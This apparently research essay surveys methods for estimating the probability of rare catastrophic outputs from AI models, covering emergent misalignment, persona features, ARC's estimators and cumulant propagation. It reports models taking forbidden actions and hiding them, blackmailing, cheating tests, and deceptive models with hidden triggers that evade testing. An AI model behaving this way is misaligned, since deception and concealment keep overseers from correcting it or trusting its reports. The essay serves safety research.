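Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the resulting model suggested robbing a bank. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity on 44 test prompts had risen most after this training. They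 then "steered" the model with each feature, adding its direction to the model's activations, and kept the ten that most affected misbehavior.

The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions made them behave better. So the feature was already in ordinary use, helping the model represent unpleasant people, before it caused any misbehavior.

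When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, the feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, even though the models still scored 0% on the test for misbehavior. Misbehavior appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code. A tester who records activations might similarly get a warning about B when the outputs show no misbehavior.

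But the researchers knew what misbehavior they were looking for and had prompts that easily produced it. Finding an unknown behavior that appears once in a billion inputs is much harder. In another test, they ranked features without using those prompts, and the toxic persona feature still ranked in the top 100. They could not say how to tell which of those 100 cause harm.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Steering an aligned model with one feature produced misbehavior in up to 62% of its answers, compared with at most 35% from training on bad data. Randomly chosen features whose activity had changed almost never had this effect. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features, and found recurring stories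 about villains and domination.

In one model, though, three different features each led to a distinct kind of misbehavior, one of which was saying that it wanted the whole world to worship it. In two of the four models, subtracting the feature that caused the most misbehavior did not reliably correct a model that had already been trained on bad data. It seems that a model can behave harmfully through several common features, so finding one of them does not account for the rest.

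Features that affect harmful outputs can also be active in harmless contexts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, and extracted a direction in the model's activations for each emotion. The "desperate" direction is active when, for instance, a user describes losing a job and facing eviction. These directions affect how often the model blackmails someone or cheats on a task in a way that still passes the tests. According to The Decoder, steering toward "desperate" made such cheating more common and steering toward "calm" made it less common.

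Earlier versions of Mythos Preview provide the closest thing to a naturally occurring rare output. On very rare occasions, they took forbidden actions and covered them up. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. Similarly, Anthropic found that the activations of a later model, Mythos 5, suggest that it represents its occasional reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

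### A rare switch for common machinery

Dedicated rare pathways may still be important. Researchers can only look inside a model during misbehavior they have caught, and misbehavior that happens often enough to catch is more likely to involve features that are often active. A pathway that has never been active in testing can't appear in these studies. Backdoor research has the opposite bias, because it examines rare pathways that someone put there on purpose.

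A single output can also involve both a common feature and a dedicated trigger. Suppose the toxic persona becomes strongly active by accident on one input in 10¹², and a hidden test for the year 2032 activates it on one input in 10⁹. An analyst who estimates how often the persona becomes active from ordinary inputs will get a probability a thousand times too low, even if they understand the persona perfectly. Understanding the common feature makes it much easier to predict what the model will do once the feature is active, but doesn't reveal everything that could activate it.

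Training may not build many such switches by itself, because a part that is active on one input in a billion receives very little training signal. Rare features are hard for an autoencoder to learn for the same reason. But in a training run of ten trillion tokens, something that occurs once in a billion tokens appears ten thousand times, and the results on memorization show that models do store rare things. A switch might also be common in training and rare only in the distribution that the testers chose.

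Near misses and coincidences are counterexamples to the idea that rare outputs must come from idle pathways. Planted triggers support that idea at least for the part of the pathway that recognizes the trigger, and memorized facts support a weaker version of it. None of these studies measures how the rare outputs of a frontier model divide among the three origins. Near misses are probably the least important origin for catastrophes, because a model doesn't produce a harmful plan with many steps by being off by one part in 2,048. Catastrophes are more likely to come from coincidences, which an estimator can handle if it gets the correlations right, or from rare switches, which it has to find.

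## Must an estimator count every pathway, or only those that carry most of the probability?

An accurate estimate can leave out most of the pathways that contribute to p, as long as it doesn't leave out too much of the probability. Suppose the omitted pathways together hold a share d of p. The estimate is then (1 − d)p, which is too low by a factor of

1/(1 − d).

Omitting half of the probability makes the estimate too low by a factor of two, and omitting nine tenths makes it too low by a factor of ten. The researchers who overlooked pathway B omitted 99.9999% and were off by a factor of a million. So an estimator only has to find a tenth of the probability to get the right order of magnitude. The number of pathways this takes depends on how evenly the probability is spread among them.

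### A thousand pathways

Suppose a thousand pathways contribute to p. If they contribute equally, an estimator needs 100 of them to reach a tenth of p. If the k-th largest contribution is proportional to 1/k, the largest accounts for about 13% of p, which exceeds a tenth by itself. If the k-th largest is proportional to 1/k², the largest accounts for about 61%, and an estimate that uses only that pathway is low by a factor of only 1.6.

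| Contribution of the k-th largest pathway | Pathways needed for a tenth of p | For half of p | For 90% of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 500 | 900 |
| Proportional to 1/k | 1 | 24 | 473 |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 1 | 1 | 6 |

These counts assume that the estimator finds the largest pathways first. If it finds a hundred at random instead, the equal case doesn't change, because any hundred pathways hold the same share of p. In the 1/k² case, a random hundred has only about a one-in-five chance of holding at least a tenth of p, because it nearly always has to include one of the two largest pathways to do so. An uneven split therefore makes estimation easier only if the estimator has some way to find the large pathways.

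There is some reason to expect that a few pathways carry most of a rare output's probability. Large-deviations theory, the mathematics of very improbable events, often shows that when such an event happens, it almost always happens in the most likely way. *Experimental Evidence of Hydrodynamic Instantons* (2019) applies this to rogue waves and finds that, for extreme enough waves, the most likely way of forming accounts for most of the probability. But *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* (2018) makes the general claim only for "many cases", and nothing guarantees that it holds for a trained network.

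Language models may often be closer to the equal case. One of the simplest rare outputs is a particular token appearing somewhere in a passage. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that the token can appear at many positions and after many different texts, so finding a single path to it is not enough to estimate the total probability.

### The part nobody has found

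Adding up the probabilities of the known pathways gives a lower bound on p, since an unknown pathway can only raise the total. Showing that this bound is close to p requires a limit on how much the unknown pathways add. If the known pathways add up to 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate is right to within a factor of ten only if the unknown ones add up to no more than 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Proving that would also prove that p is at most 10⁻⁹. So anyone who can certify that they have found enough of the pathways already has a fairly tight upper bound on p.

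One pathway out of a thousand may well be enough to estimate the probability, but we would have to know something about the other 999 to confirm that. I think this is the main difficulty with counting only the dominant pathways.

An estimate may miss something large without giving any warning sign. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows why. The paper is about testing self-driving cars and other safety-critical machines, but its example uses a single random number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The rare event is that the number lands above one threshold or below another.

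Suppose the thresholds are 5 and −4, and an analyst who knows only about the upper one uses importance sampling, drawing from a bell curve centered on 5 and reweighting the results. Ten thousand draws give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with an apparent standard error of about 2.4%. The true probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 110 times the estimate, because the region below −4 holds 99% of it. A draw from the shifted bell curve lands in that region about once in 10¹⁹ tries, so the analyst would see no sign of it in the sample. The method is still correct on average, but only because such a draw would carry an enormous weight.

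Yang and colleagues encounter the same problem with language models. Their importance sampling method changes a model's weights until a rare output becomes common. To check the result, they monitor the effective sample size, which measures how even the reweighting factors are. They warn that it can be high even when unseen routes make the true error arbitrarily large. Training the model toward the routes that are easy to find may also make the other routes rarer, and so harder to discover.

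A valid upper bound has to include every condition that might be dangerous. Arief and colleagues train a classifier to mark out a region that contains all the dangerous conditions. They can guarantee this when danger is monotone, meaning that if some disturbance causes a crash, any larger disturbance does too. Each safe test then shows that all milder conditions are also safe, and the classifier treats a condition as safe only if some test has ruled out danger there. A crude classifier therefore gives a loose but valid bound. Language models don't have this monotone property, because adding a word to a harmless prompt can make it harmful, and adding another can make it harmless again.

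### What the three goals require

An upper bound therefore has to cover every pathway, though it can cover most of them crudely. In the 1/k² case, if researchers understand the six largest pathways, which contribute about 91% of p, and can only cap the other 994, the bound is about 1.8 times p even when every cap is ten times too high. If all pathways contribute equally and researchers understand a hundred of them, equally loose caps on the rest give a bound of 9.1 times p. Either bound would be very useful, but both require a cap that covers the pathways nobody has identified.

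A point estimate needs the dominant pathways and some reason, even if short of proof, to believe that the rest are small. Researchers might treat the remainder statistically, or check whether their latest discoveries have added much to the total. That check works if they tend to find large pathways before small ones, but it fails for a pathway like B, which can turn up last and still be larger than everything found before it.

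It also matters which kind of error does more harm. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while people sensitive to false alarms may prefer one with less bias. When a search finds no failures, the zero it returns is a valid lower bound, but it doesn't help an auditor.

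Finding one pathway may be enough to show that a model is dangerous. If the threshold is a probability of 10⁻¹², a pathway that contributes 10⁻¹⁰ is enough to fail the model, because other pathways can only add to the total. Showing that a model is safe is much harder. If the known pathways add up to 10⁻¹⁵, the model is below the threshold only if the unknown pathways add less than about 10⁻¹², and showing that requires an upper bound on their total contribution.

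### Deliberate and accidental catastrophes

The Alignment Research Center argued in 2024 that this third goal does not require precise estimates, because deliberate catastrophes are much more likely than accidental ones. Catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by chance, but a deceptive model will sometimes choose to take one. Even if it is extremely good at recognizing tests, it will occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity.

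Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps, and at each step a benign model has a 1% chance of taking the harmful option by accident. If these accidents are independent, the model completes the plan with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Now suppose a deceptive model mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a billion inputs, and then carries out the plan. Its probability is 10⁻⁹. Each estimate could be wrong by ninety orders of magnitude in either direction, and the deceptive model's would still be higher.

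But the slips may not be independent. If something like GPT-4o's toxic persona feature were activated by accident, the model might take all hundred steps without any further accidents. If this happens on one input in 10¹², the accidental catastrophe is only a thousand times less likely than the deliberate one, and an estimator would need to be accurate to within a factor of about thirty. One could reply that a model with such a feature isn't really safe, and that developers would want to know about it anyway.

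ARC's claim holds up best for a deceptive model that acts at random. ARC notes that a model could behave catastrophically with a small constant probability, low enough that it probably wouldn't do so in training but high enough that it would at some point in deployment. If the probability is 10⁻¹¹ per input, there is about a 1% chance of catastrophic behavior during a billion training inputs, but about ten instances are expected over a trillion inputs in deployment. The choice of test distribution doesn't matter here because the probability is the same on all of them.

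ARC itself describes several ways the comparison can fail, including false alarms. Suppose the catastrophe detector wrongly flags a benign model's harmless action once in ten million inputs, giving the model a p of 10⁻⁷. A deceptive model with the same false alarms and a deliberate catastrophe once in a billion inputs has a p only 1% higher, so telling them apart would require the precision that ARC hoped to do without. Wu and Hilton call for a demanding definition of catastrophe to prevent such false alarms.

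The detector can also miss real catastrophes. If it catches only one harmful action in a million, the deceptive model's p falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵, which is still far above 10⁻²⁰⁰. But if the detector has no chance of catching any of the harmful actions the model takes, p is zero.

The most serious failure comes from triggers that the testers cannot produce. Matolcsi discusses an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who don't know them have to guess. A random prime of the right length has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁵ of being one of the factors. On that distribution, the deliberate catastrophe is far less likely than a catastrophe from the benign model, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰.

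Matolcsi adds that training a model to lower such a tiny estimate would probably not change the model's plan, because the training signal would be too small relative to the noise. ARC accepts that its basic method fails in cases like this. It hopes that a better estimator could use any information the model has about the inputs it will encounter, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

Even where the claim holds, it removes only the need for precision. The estimator still has to find the pathway behind the deliberate catastrophe.

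### Finding the pathways that matter

Some practical methods search for likely routes while the model is writing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that starts many passages and periodically shifts its sampling budget toward the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare output. It estimates this likelihood from the model's internal representations, so a partial reading of the network can already help find important routes.

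The ideal guide to the dominant pathways would be the exact probability that each unfinished passage ends in the rare output. Yang and colleagues explain that nobody can use this guide because computing it means adding up every possible continuation. GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible passages of just ten tokens. Also, before the model has written anything, this probability is p itself, the quantity being estimated.

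Real methods have to use a rougher guide, and some kinds of roughness do more harm than others. Suppose we want to know how often an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. We could steer the agent toward delete commands in general, since every such incident includes one. Many of the resulting samples will be attempts that fail for lack of permission, but these only waste computing time. A guide that leaves out some kinds of incident is much worse, because the rest of the method can't recover them.

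ARC's idea, at least until early 2025, was to work backward from the catastrophe detector. This would mean joining the model and the detector into a single network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe, then asking which properties of an action could produce a 1, which parts of the model could give an action those properties, and so on back toward the input. In the 20-direction example, this would find the features that push an action in those directions and skip parts of the model that only affect the action's grammar. It should also find the "lethality" feature, which directly affects the detector's output.

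It isn't clear how to carry a signal backward in this way. The standard technique, backpropagation, measures how a slight change in each part of a network would affect the output on a given input. In many networks, an idle neuron outputs exactly zero, and slightly changing its input usually has no effect. Backpropagation on ordinary inputs could therefore miss pathway B completely. The signal would have to come from the weights, and Matolcsi says ARC had no plan for propagating it.

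Without such a signal, ARC faced a problem that Matolcsi calls capacity allocation. The program that searches for explanations would be limited to a percentage of the computing power used in training, and would need to use it on the parts of the model where deception could be hidden. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. If the search rewards deeper explanations, it could use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned and which has nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous.

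In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, another post in the same sequence, Matolcsi argues that using a detector to define what matters wouldn't help much. The trusted model that acts as the detector would probably be slow, because it would reason at length about each action. In the simplest version, it solves the task itself and checks whether the faster, untrusted model gives the same answer.

Suppose the fast model is a strong chess program and the slow one is minimax, which chooses a move by searching every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching the program's neural activations to parts of that search. Tracing the detector's answer back into the fast model would require explaining why the two models usually agree. Matolcsi worries that the approach is circular, because that explanation may itself depend on facts about the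 outside world, such as what a web search returns.

The chess example is a worst case, since a detector that slow would be useless in practice. Matolcsi also grants that the right parts of the fast model could in principle be enough to predict the slow one's answer, because both solve the same problems. For deliberate harm, it may be better to work backward from features like those for concealment in Claude Mythos Preview than from the detector. That would only help with kinds of deception whose features researchers can already recognize.

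ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer needs capacity allocation, because it now plans to explain everything the network has learned. Under this plan, ARC doesn't have to choose the right pathways, but it also can't save work by ignoring the others.

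## Can the unexplained remainder be estimated without being understood?

Even if an estimator must account for every pathway, it may not have to find each one. It can use a default estimate for whatever remains unanalyzed, namely the value that remainder would typically have if its parts were random or independent of one another. If the default is good, a single calculation covers any number of pathways. This is the best mathematical answer to the premise that an accurate estimator must represent every rare pathway, and it works very well for some kinds of random object.

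### Formulas that nobody has analyzed

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the idea with 3-SAT, a problem from logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins three true-or-false variables with "or" and may negate some of them. The chance that the formula holds when a coin flip sets each variable corresponds to a tail probability. Nobody knows a feasible way to compute this chance for large formulas in general, but it is easy to guess.

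A clause fails only when all three of its parts are false. This happens for one of the eight settings of its variables, so the clause holds with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a formula with C clauses would hold with probability (7/8)^C.

ARC's example has five variables and three clauses:

- x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true
- x₂ is false, or x₃ is true, or x₅ is false
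- x₂ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₅ is true

The default estimate is (7/8)³, or about 0.67. The true probability is 0.625, since 20 of the 32 possible settings satisfy all three clauses. The default is slightly too high because no setting breaks two of these clauses at once. For instance, the first clause can fail only if x₃ is true, and the second only if x₃ is false. Each clause rules out four settings, so without overlap the three rule out 12. If the clauses were independent, some settings would break more than one, and fewer would be ruled out in total.

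For random formulas, though, the default is exactly right on average. Fix one setting of the variables, then draw a clause by picking three different variables and flipping a coin to decide whether to negate each. The clause fails on that setting only if all three coins come out the wrong way, which has probability 1/8. The draws are independent, so C random clauses all hold on that setting with probability (7/8)^C. The same is true of every other setting, so the average fraction of settings that satisfy a random formula is also (7/8)^C. This calculation only needs the draws to be independent, so it doesn't require examining any formula, however entangled its clauses are.

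However, the default can be too high for nearly all formulas of a given size and much too low for a few. For 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the default is about 10⁻²⁶¹. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, so formulas of this size have about 10⁴⁰ solutions on average. Yet almost all large random formulas with that many clauses per variable have no solutions. Zweig, Palla and Vicsek (2010) explain in *What makes a phase transition?* that a minority of formulas with very many solutions dominates the average.

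ARC argues that an estimate made without understanding the remainder can still be the most reasonable one available. Suppose a function is equally likely to output 0 on all of its N inputs or to output 1 on exactly one of them, and nobody can feasibly tell which. The sensible estimate of the probability that a random input produces a 1 is 1/(2N), although the true value is either 0 or 1/N. This is a fair standard for a guess, but someone deciding whether a particular model is safe might want more.

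One can often improve a default estimate without analyzing everything. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated. Setting it to true satisfies all 20, and the estimate for the rest of the formula rises to about 14 times the default. Setting it to false leaves each of those clauses with only two other variables that could satisfy it, and the estimate falls to about a twentieth of the default. The average of the two cases is about seven times the default. This correction uses one observation about one variable and keeps the default for everything else.

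Combining many such corrections is harder. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests linear regression, which reduces the average error but can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a more systematic method, which multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the running result after each step, keeping the information most likely to matter for the remaining clauses. On random 3-SAT formulas, this method roughly matches or beats sampling, apart from logarithmic factors.

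### Cumulants in a random network

The same approach works for some neural networks. Wu and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to every neuron, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer. The weights are independent random draws from a bell curve with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent draws from one with variance 1.

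The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all inputs. The algorithm uses that network's weights, so its estimate differs from network to network, whereas the estimate (7/8)^C is the same for every formula with C clauses.

What the algorithm tracks are cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which record how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. For two neurons,

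average of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

Third-order cumulants describe lopsidedness in a single neuron and three-way relationships that pairwise relationships don't account for, and higher orders continue the pattern. For a bell curve, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so a list of cumulants describes a bell curve plus corrections.

At the input layer all the cumulants are known. The algorithm then carries them through the network by alternating two steps:

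1. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in an exactly known way. A new mean is a weighted sum of the old means, and a new covariance is a sum of old covariances, each multiplied by two weights.
2. Applying ReLU requires an approximation. The algorithm starts by treating each neuron's input as a bell curve, for which there are exact formulas, and then adds corrections from the higher cumulants it is tracking.

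For example, if a neuron's input has mean 0 and variance 1, its output after ReLU has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. If the inputs of two such neurons have a small covariance, ReLU reduces it to about a quarter. At the last layer, the algorithm returns its estimate of the mean.

The method can't track every cumulant because there are too many. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means and about 65,000 second-order entries, but almost 17 million third-order entries and over 4 billion fourth-order ones, counting repeats. So the method sets a highest order K and, by default, estimates nearly every cumulant above it as zero. This is reasonable in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many inputs with unrelated weights, and such sums tend toward a bell curve.

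The default has to be applied with care. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so it shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron doesn't. Wu and colleagues therefore handle cumulants that repeat a neuron separately, and for odd K they also keep one summary number from the next order up. When they removed these two adjustments, the algorithm's error stopped falling as the width increased. So even in a completely random network, someone has to work out which terms are safe to drop.

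### How much faster than sampling

To get a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes on the order of n² arithmetic steps because each layer has n² weights. The total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of their algorithm matches this, and that a version with a more compact way of storing the cumulants takes only

n/ε²,

which is faster by a factor of n.

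The theorem requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the width grows. Its guarantee covers the average error over random weights, so individual networks may do worse. The faster version also requires a fairly demanding error target, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². The proof assumes that the activation function is a polynomial. ReLU is not, but the algorithm works with it in practice.

In tests on ReLU networks with a width of 256, the compact versions needed about a thousand times less arithmetic than sampling for the same accuracy with two hidden layers. With four hidden layers, they usually needed 10 to 100 times less, and sometimes over 100 times less. With eight, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Counting arithmetic also somewhat overstates the algorithm's practical advantage. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random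 MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

These methods are weaker on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If it grows at that rate, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width makes the error 8^K times larger, or 512 times for K = 3. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since organized a contest to improve its estimators for random networks, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The contest's host, AIcrowd, says that ARC's methods break down as depth grows. In a survey titled *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant judged this family of methods "closed as a competitor" for networks of width 256 and depth 32.

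Sampling's error doesn't grow with depth, and ARC thinks it should be possible to find a mechanistic method with the same property. For now, the default is reliable only for random networks that are much wider than they are deep.

### Rare events in a random network

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks again had a width of 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold as one. The algorithm tracked cumulants up to the third order and used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs.

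With that many runs, sampling isn't useful for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, because guessing zero has a smaller average error. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. At that level, sampling would return zero about 99 times in 100, and a single hit would make its estimate a hundred times too high. Reducing its error to 30% would take about 11 hits on average, which requires about 6.3 million runs, over a thousand times the algorithm's budget.

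This advantage is bigger than the one for ordinary averages at the same width and depth, and the algorithm achieves it without identifying any mechanism. It doesn't determine which neurons push the final score above 3, or find any input that produces such a score. It reads every weight, so in a sense it accounts for every pathway, but only through the pathways' combined effect on the cumulants.

Comparison with simpler methods suggests that the third-order cumulants make the algorithm more accurate. One method, a form of activation extrapolation, used samples to measure the mean and variance of the final score and estimated the tail from a bell curve. It did worse than the algorithm, mostly because it ignored the higher cumulants, which strongly affect the tail. For example, if a score has variance 1 and a third cumulant of only 0.05, its distribution is very slightly lopsided, but the first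 correction to the bell curve doubles the probability of a score more than five standard deviations above the mean. Another method also measured the third cumulant by sampling. It did better than the bell curve but worse than the algorithm, which computes that cumulant more accurately from the weights.

The algorithm beat every other method until the probabilities fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit. Below that, no method did significantly better than guessing zero. Corrections matter more for rarer events, so the ones the algorithm drops probably become too important to ignore.

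Random networks should also be the easy case, because many weights would have to line up by chance to produce a switch like pathway B. In a wide random network, a high final score is much more likely to come from many small contributions that happen to align. The experiment is good evidence that a default can cover huge numbers of such contributions, but it provides little evidence about switches.

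### Where independence goes wrong

Defaults can fail badly on objects that someone designed. In his thesis, Gabriel Wu uses independence to estimate how many ways there are to fill in a Sudoku grid. There are 9⁸¹ ways to write digits in the squares, and each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes must contain every digit once. A randomly filled row, column or box does so with probability 9!/9⁹, a little under one in a thousand. Treating the 27 constraints as independent gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵ valid grids. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹, so the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10²⁶.

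A better estimate starts with the nine boxes filled in correctly and treats only the rows and columns as independent. This gives about 15,000 grids, which is much better but still far too low. Because of how the constraints overlap, they are much easier to satisfy together than if they were independent, and an estimator has to account for that.

Training can have a similar effect. The Alignment Research Center points out that treating a formula as random gives a very bad estimate if training selected the formula because it holds often. Suppose someone picks a secret setting of 20 variables, then draws random clauses and throws away any that the secret setting breaks, until 200 remain. The default estimate of the chance that a random setting satisfies all 200 is (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². But the secret setting, which plays much the same role as a backdoor trigger, satisfies every clause.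 A random setting matches it about one time in a million, so the default is too low by a factor of at least 380,000.

Throwing away the clauses that the secret setting breaks makes each part of a remaining clause true under that setting four times in seven instead of half the time. An estimator that measured how lopsided each variable is could detect this and raise its estimate.

A more careful designer can hide that trace by keeping only clauses in which the secret setting makes either exactly one part or all three parts true. Each part is then true half the time, and each pair of parts also looks random. The selection is visible only when all three parts are examined together. An estimator that tracks individual variables and pairs would find nothing unusual and return the default.

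Cumulant propagation has the same weakness, because it drops high-order cumulants. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a network with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and arbitrary output weights. Some choices of output weights combine the hidden neurons so that the simple patterns cancel and a complicated one remains. The high-order cumulants that the algorithm drops may then be the largest and matter most. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work in this case.

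The alternative is to give the estimator extra information about the network, which ARC calls advice. Here the advice is the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The estimator still has to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on this problem, but not a full solution, and the problem involves a two-layer network in which only one layer is trained.

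### A repair that leaves the function unexplained

Missing a connection between layers causes a different kind of failure. In the earlier example of two layers that compute the same yes-or-no function, h(x), layer-by-layer modeling gives a probability of 0.5 that the answers match, when the true probability is 1. This happens because, after the first layer, the estimator keeps only a summary that treats h(x) as a coin flip unrelated to x, with no record of how the network computed it.

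The Alignment Research Center hopes to fix this by detecting that both layers do the same computation. The estimator could then use one coin flip for both layers and get the right answer, even if h is too complicated to understand. Knowing how two parts are related can therefore sometimes replace analyzing each one.

But the repair requires modeling all the layers together, and the estimator may then allow combinations of activations that can never occur. If the network checks its computations by comparing those activations, the estimator will predict that the checks sometimes fail when they never do.

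If an estimation method allows only combinations that some input produces, its answer is exact for some distribution of inputs. It then can't give a small positive probability, such as the 1/(2N) in the earlier example, to an output that might be impossible without in effect knowing an input that produces it. ARC suggests tracking summary statistics that need not belong to any consistent distribution, but it doesn't have a general method for doing this.

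### From every mechanism to every learned one

These failures all involve some regularity that a random object would be very unlikely to have. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) generalizes this, saying that whenever a default fails badly, there should be a structural reason that one can point out to the estimator. This belief is not a theorem, but mathematicians often reason similarly when they treat prime numbers as random until they find a reason not to.

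Independence has some theoretical support as a starting point. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) find in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if the function applied to each neuron averages to zero. ReLU does not meet that condition because its output is never negative.

Even a structured network has leftover details that need no explanation. The Alignment Research Center imagines a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first 10. It outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations of those 10 bits. An explanation has to mention that the other 90 bits don't matter, because that is part of the circuit's structure. The 49% is just luck, since 1,024 coin flips could easily come out that way.

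The estimator can find the 49% by trying all 1,024 combinations. If there is time to try only half, it can count the rest as 50/50, which gives a typical error of about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for sampling with the same number of runs. The explanation must specify where these details are but need not cover them.

Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network in the same way, as a structured part that training selected plus a random part. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the results on random networks are a large part of the base case. The inductive step is to update the estimator's advice after each small change during training, so that it always identifies which higher-order terms have become important.

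The advice could be encoded as a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The Alignment Research Center doesn't think this works quite as stated. For example, a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is very hard to reverse. The structure that matters would then be in the scrambled result, and a description of the weights could miss it.

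In the 2026 paper's only training experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small network, of width 8, to imitate a random network of width 16, using estimates from cumulant propagation in place of sampled errors. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random networks, and a network stops being random as soon as training begins.

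An accurate estimator therefore doesn't need to represent every rare pathway. In a wide random network, the pathways that arise by chance are far too numerous to list, but cumulant propagation accounts for their combined effect without identifying any of them. The default can't be relied on to account for whatever training added. If B is a learned switch, an estimator that treats the weights as random will return a probability close to what it would have returned without B.

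How much work this saves depends on how much of a trained network is learned structure. In a frontier model, learned structure may be most of what anyone cares about, including any plan to misbehave in 2032. Nobody has shown, even on a small scale, how to combine a complete account of learned structure with a default for the rest. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), not speaking for the whole organization, wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The researcher also wrote that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

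## What have tail estimates on trained language models needed to know?

Nobody has a complete account of what any trained language model has learned, but researchers have estimated tail probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ for such models and checked many of the results. If those estimates are accurate, some tail probabilities can be estimated without a complete account. The results are evidence about dedicated rare pathways only if the researchers tested outputs that depend on such pathways.

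### The first systematic comparison

Wu and Hilton were the first to systematically compare tail estimators on language models. They used transformers (the standard architecture) with one, two and four layers. The rare output was again one particular token, from a vocabulary of 48,262.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, jumbled Spanish words, and a sentence in which someone screams random capital letters. For each model and distribution, the paper used 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often the model output each token, then selected at most 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

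Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. One samples the token at each position separately, favoring tokens likely to raise the target's score. It finds these using gradients, which measure how a slight change to the input would change that score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The remaining two estimators, the simple bell-curve fit and a new method called quadratic logit decomposition, use activation extrapolation.

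The table gives the factor by which each estimator was typically off (the root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale, with squared errors averaged over the eight distributions). The constant guess shows how accurate an estimate can be without any information about the particular token.

| Estimator | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
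| Bell-curve fit | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
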